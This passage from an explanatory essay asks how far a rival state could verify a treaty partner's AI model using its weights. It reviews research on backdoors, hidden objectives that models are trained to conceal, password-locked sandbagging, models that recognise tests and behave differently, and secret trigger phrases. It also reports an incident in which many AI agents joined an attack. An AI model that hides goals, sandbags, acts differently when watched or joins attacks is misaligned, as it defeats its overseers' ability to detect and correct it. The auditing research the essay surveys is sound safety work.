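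Better tools might also never find some deliberately hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain training methods, a developer can plant behaviour that no feasible inspection would find, even with full access to the model. Those methods are simpler than the ones behind large language models, so nobody knows whether A could do the same to the model it hands over, but B can't assume that a thorough enough search would find everything.

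### Searching for hidden behaviour

Without a proof, B has to search for signs that the model would break the treaty. Researchers test such searches with auditing games, in which one group gives a model a secret flaw and another group tries to find it. In a game Anthropic ran in 2025, the model had learned to seek high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the system that graded it, and to hide this. Its objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

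Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for analysing its internal activity. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded in only 13% of its attempts, partly because it tended to stick to an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The agents relied heavily on the internal analysis and the search of the training data. If A disclosed only its weights, B could not search the training data.

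Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

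With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many text openings, which the investigated model continued outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools for examining internal activity were less effective. They helped somewhat with the easiest models, but on the hardest ones, where the success rate averaged 22.2%, no tool of any kind raised it by more than about two percentage points.

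Some of the failures came from the investigator. When the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, one tool turned up text about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator with more time would probably find more, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and each investigation was short. But a real auditor wouldn't know which of the ten guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviour instilled by brief extra training may be easier to find than behaviour that develops gradually.

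An experiment led by the UK AI Security Institute comes closer to A and B's situation because its auditors faced people who were trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

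With the weights and 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three innocent ones. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they had two of the five right, slightly worse than chance. The experiment had only one team of auditors and too few models to give a reliable error rate. But the false accusations matter as much as the miss, because B could wreck a working treaty by accusing A of sabotage that hadn't happened.

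Training was still the most useful thing the auditors did. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to the kind of question it was failing restored its full ability every time. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. That may not matter for A and B's testing duty. If B wants to know whether A's model can help to make a biological weapon, it can train its copy on a correct example and test what the copy can do, without deciding whether A had hidden anything.

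B would need the right examples, however, because training on other kinds of question didn't restore the hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for some other reason.

### Reading a model's internal activity

When a model processes an input, its units pass one another numbers called activations. These change with the input, while the weights stay the same. Researchers hope to find information in the activations that does not appear in the model's answers.

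A linear probe is one of the simplest tools for reading a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a chosen number and adds up the results. A high total might indicate deception. Researchers choose the numbers using examples of honest and dishonest answers. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly identified one of the sandbagging models across many tests, while reading its answers had not reliably identified it. But the probes also gave high totals for the innocent models' double negatives, and the auditors had trouble deciding which results to trust.

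Other tools describe a model's activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions in plain language about activations. These oracles did at least as well as the best earlier methods on auditing tests. An oracle is usually a slightly retrained copy of the model it examines, so B would need A's weights to make one.

B would also need to know when the oracle's answers are reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after further training, and stresses that information can be present in the activations even when the oracle cannot put it into words. B could therefore get a falsely reassuring answer to the question it cared about most.

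*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) examines ways to tell an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. The best methods that needed no labelled examples ranked a right answer above a wrong one about two-thirds of the time or more, compared with half by chance. The paper describes auditing without a list of possible secrets as both the hardest case and the most important, because somebody looking for a hidden objective doesn't know what it is. B would often have no such list.

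Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that doesn't require the auditor to choose a question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which favours more informative explanations. The paper applied the method to the model that put chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor using the method found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time without seeing any of the training data responsible. Without the method, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for internal analysis.

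This is real progress for somebody in B's position, who might have only the weights. But the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, and the explanations can be wrong. One referred to a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Anthropic can catch such mistakes by checking the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it generates hundreds of tokens about every activation it examines.

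### Models that recognise tests

B could run its copy of A's model in thousands of simulated situations and observe how the model behaved, even without looking inside it. The results would be misleading if the model detected simulations and behaved differently in them.

Anthropic's new method suggests that current models often recognise tests without mentioning it. In one coding test, Claude had the chance to take destructive actions, such as deleting important files. It never wrote that it suspected a test, but the explanations of its activations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time. The figure was 26% on a widely used set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations with users.

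These figures depend on explanations that can be mistaken, and they don't show that suspicion changed what the model did. Still, B should worry about the difference between tests and real use. If a model attacks only when it is confident that the situation is real, B could run any number of unconvincing simulations and never see an attack.

Unlike chat access, the weights would let B look for signs of suspicion in the model's activations, set aside the tests where it found them and make the rest more realistic. B could also try to suppress the suspicion by altering the activations, which is called steering. But steering can create behaviour as well as reveal it. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the steering often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the investigators did worse than with chat alone.

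A hostile developer can train its model to misbehave only after a secret phrase, like the password in the sandbagging game. This is more dependable than hoping the model will recognise tests. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token phrases, so B couldn't find the right one by guessing. B would have to find some trace of it in the weights or activations.

### What published weights have added

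Open-weight models offer a rough natural experiment, because outsiders have had complete copies of them for years. The tests described earlier, of DeepSeek's models and other open-weight models, mostly covered things that testers can learn just by asking the model questions. Having the weights mainly makes such tests more trustworthy, because the developer can't see the questions or change the model during the test.

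The sandbagging auditors could restore hidden abilities only because they could train the model, which users of a chat service normally can't do. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work by Minder and others, who compared a model's activations before and after narrow extra training. An AI agent given that comparison could identify the subject of the training much more accurately than one that could only ask the model questions. If A disclosed both its original model and the version adapted for military use, B might work out what the adaptation was for.

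Weights can also help with tests that don't analyze the model's internals. The most successful tool in *AuditBench* requires running the model without the usual chat format. Many public services don't offer this, but anyone with the weights can do it.

In all these academic experiments, the researchers knew the secret because they had planted it or knew who had. They could therefore measure success, but the experiments don't show how well inspectors would uncover a secret that a government had spent years preparing.

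### Finding a fault, estimating a rate and ruling one out

How useful A's weights are to B depends on what B wants to conclude. A fault is the easiest thing to establish, because one good example is enough. If B finds a realistic instruction that makes its copy of the model attack a simulated power station, A can confirm the result by running the same instruction on the same weights, and neither state has to understand why the model did it.

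The example has to be realistic. If B used the weights to construct a string of nonsense that tricked the model into attacking, this would show that A's agents were vulnerable to manipulation, but not that they were likely to attack in normal use.

Suppose B runs 10,000 tests and the model breaks the rules in 12. The estimated rate of misbehaviour is 0.12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.21%. This estimate applies to real use only if the tests are a representative sample of the situations the model will face. A's sealed records could supply examples of its agents' everyday work, but not of a future military crisis, which matters far more to B.

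Ruling out a fault is much harder. If B runs $n$ tests and finds no fault, it can exclude only fault rates above about $3/n$, as with the sampling of A's traffic, and it learns nothing about a behaviour whose trigger never appears in the tests. Formal proof could rule out such faults, but it is not yet possible for models of this size. Scher and Thiergart expect that states may be unable to verify many important properties of AI systems even once they can securely test the right model, because the science of evaluation is still young.

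### How well do owners predict their own models?

A developer has everything B could receive from it and usually more, including the weights, the training data, records of earlier versions and the people who built the model. How well the developer predicts its own model's behaviour is therefore a useful guide to how well B could predict it.

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 agents built with OpenAI models took part in an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI had not foreseen. If the agents had acted independently, each would have had about a 58% chance of joining in, and OpenAI would probably have noticed such a strong tendency in tests of single agents. It seems more likely that the agents joined because of their circumstances and their effects on one another, neither of which is in the weights. Even with a perfect copy of the model, B could have missed the danger unless it had also simulated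 a large group of agents in a similar setting.

One failure doesn't show that nobody could have predicted the attack. OpenAI's internal tests did catch faults in a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before any public release. A rival with the same weights could have run similar tests and might have found the same faults. But only OpenAI could be expected to act on them, since it had the power to hold the model back. Under a treaty, B would likewise have to persuade A to act on any faults B found.

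Anthropic's experience shows that a model's owner learns a lot from material other than the weights. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic used explanations of the model's activations to help trace the problem to particular training data. With only the weights, B could have seen the strange answers and perhaps formed a theory about the cause, but it couldn't have checked the theory against the training data.

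A rival has one advantage over the owner because it brings different assumptions and a stronger motive to find something wrong with the model. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's results had helped it learn about the limitations of its own models.

### Could more advanced AI read other models?

B might have its own AI system do the inspection, but Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, explains why this might not make as much difference as some people expect. The systems that developers have built come from large-scale training and are messy and opaque, more like brains. Two of them could be much harder for each other to understand than two people are, since people share an evolutionary history that adapted them for cooperation. Early writing on AI safety had often assumed that advanced AI would have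 an elegant design that another advanced AI could simply read.

Leskelä compares the problem to predicting the behaviour of a nematode, a worm with 302 neurons. Scientists have billions of neurons each and know how the worm's neurons connect, but after years of work they still don't fully understand its behaviour. Greater intelligence might therefore not be enough to understand another mind. She also argues that a party able to interpret an agent's decisions may still be unable to simulate them in a particular negotiation, especially when the agent has reasons to mislead.

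B would have more information than the comparison with the worm suggests. It would have every number in A's model and could run the model perfectly, whereas nobody can simply run the worm's wiring diagram, because it doesn't show exactly how each neuron affects the next. B could place its copy in an imaginary crisis, offer it a chance to break the treaty and watch what it does. B's AI could do this without understanding the model, but it would need to invent situations that the model couldn't distinguish from real ones.

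Leskelä accepts that the obstacles might shrink. Advanced AI could discover simpler designs that are easier to read, and might adopt them because agents that others can trust get better deals. But inspecting the redesigned agent wouldn't reveal what it had done before the redesign, such as leaving instructions somewhere for another program to carry out.

AI is already improving inspection. The oracles and written explanations both use language models to read activations. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the tool that came second in the verification competition, working with two researchers over about two months. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both states could eventually examine a model and report only its conclusion, which would let the states check complicated properties without exposing anything else. They say this depends on favourable progress in AI.

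The same progress would help A hide things. In *AuditBench*, models given the more demanding training against confessing were the hardest to audit, and A could test its concealment against every published tool before handing the model over. If A's agents could also study B's inspectors, each side would be trying to predict the other's predictions, as in the games between programs.

As with stored audit records, B could re-examine the file later with better tools, which might deter A from planting hidden behaviour. But if that behaviour is an attack on B's power stations, B needs to find it before A's agents use it, with the tools available at the time.
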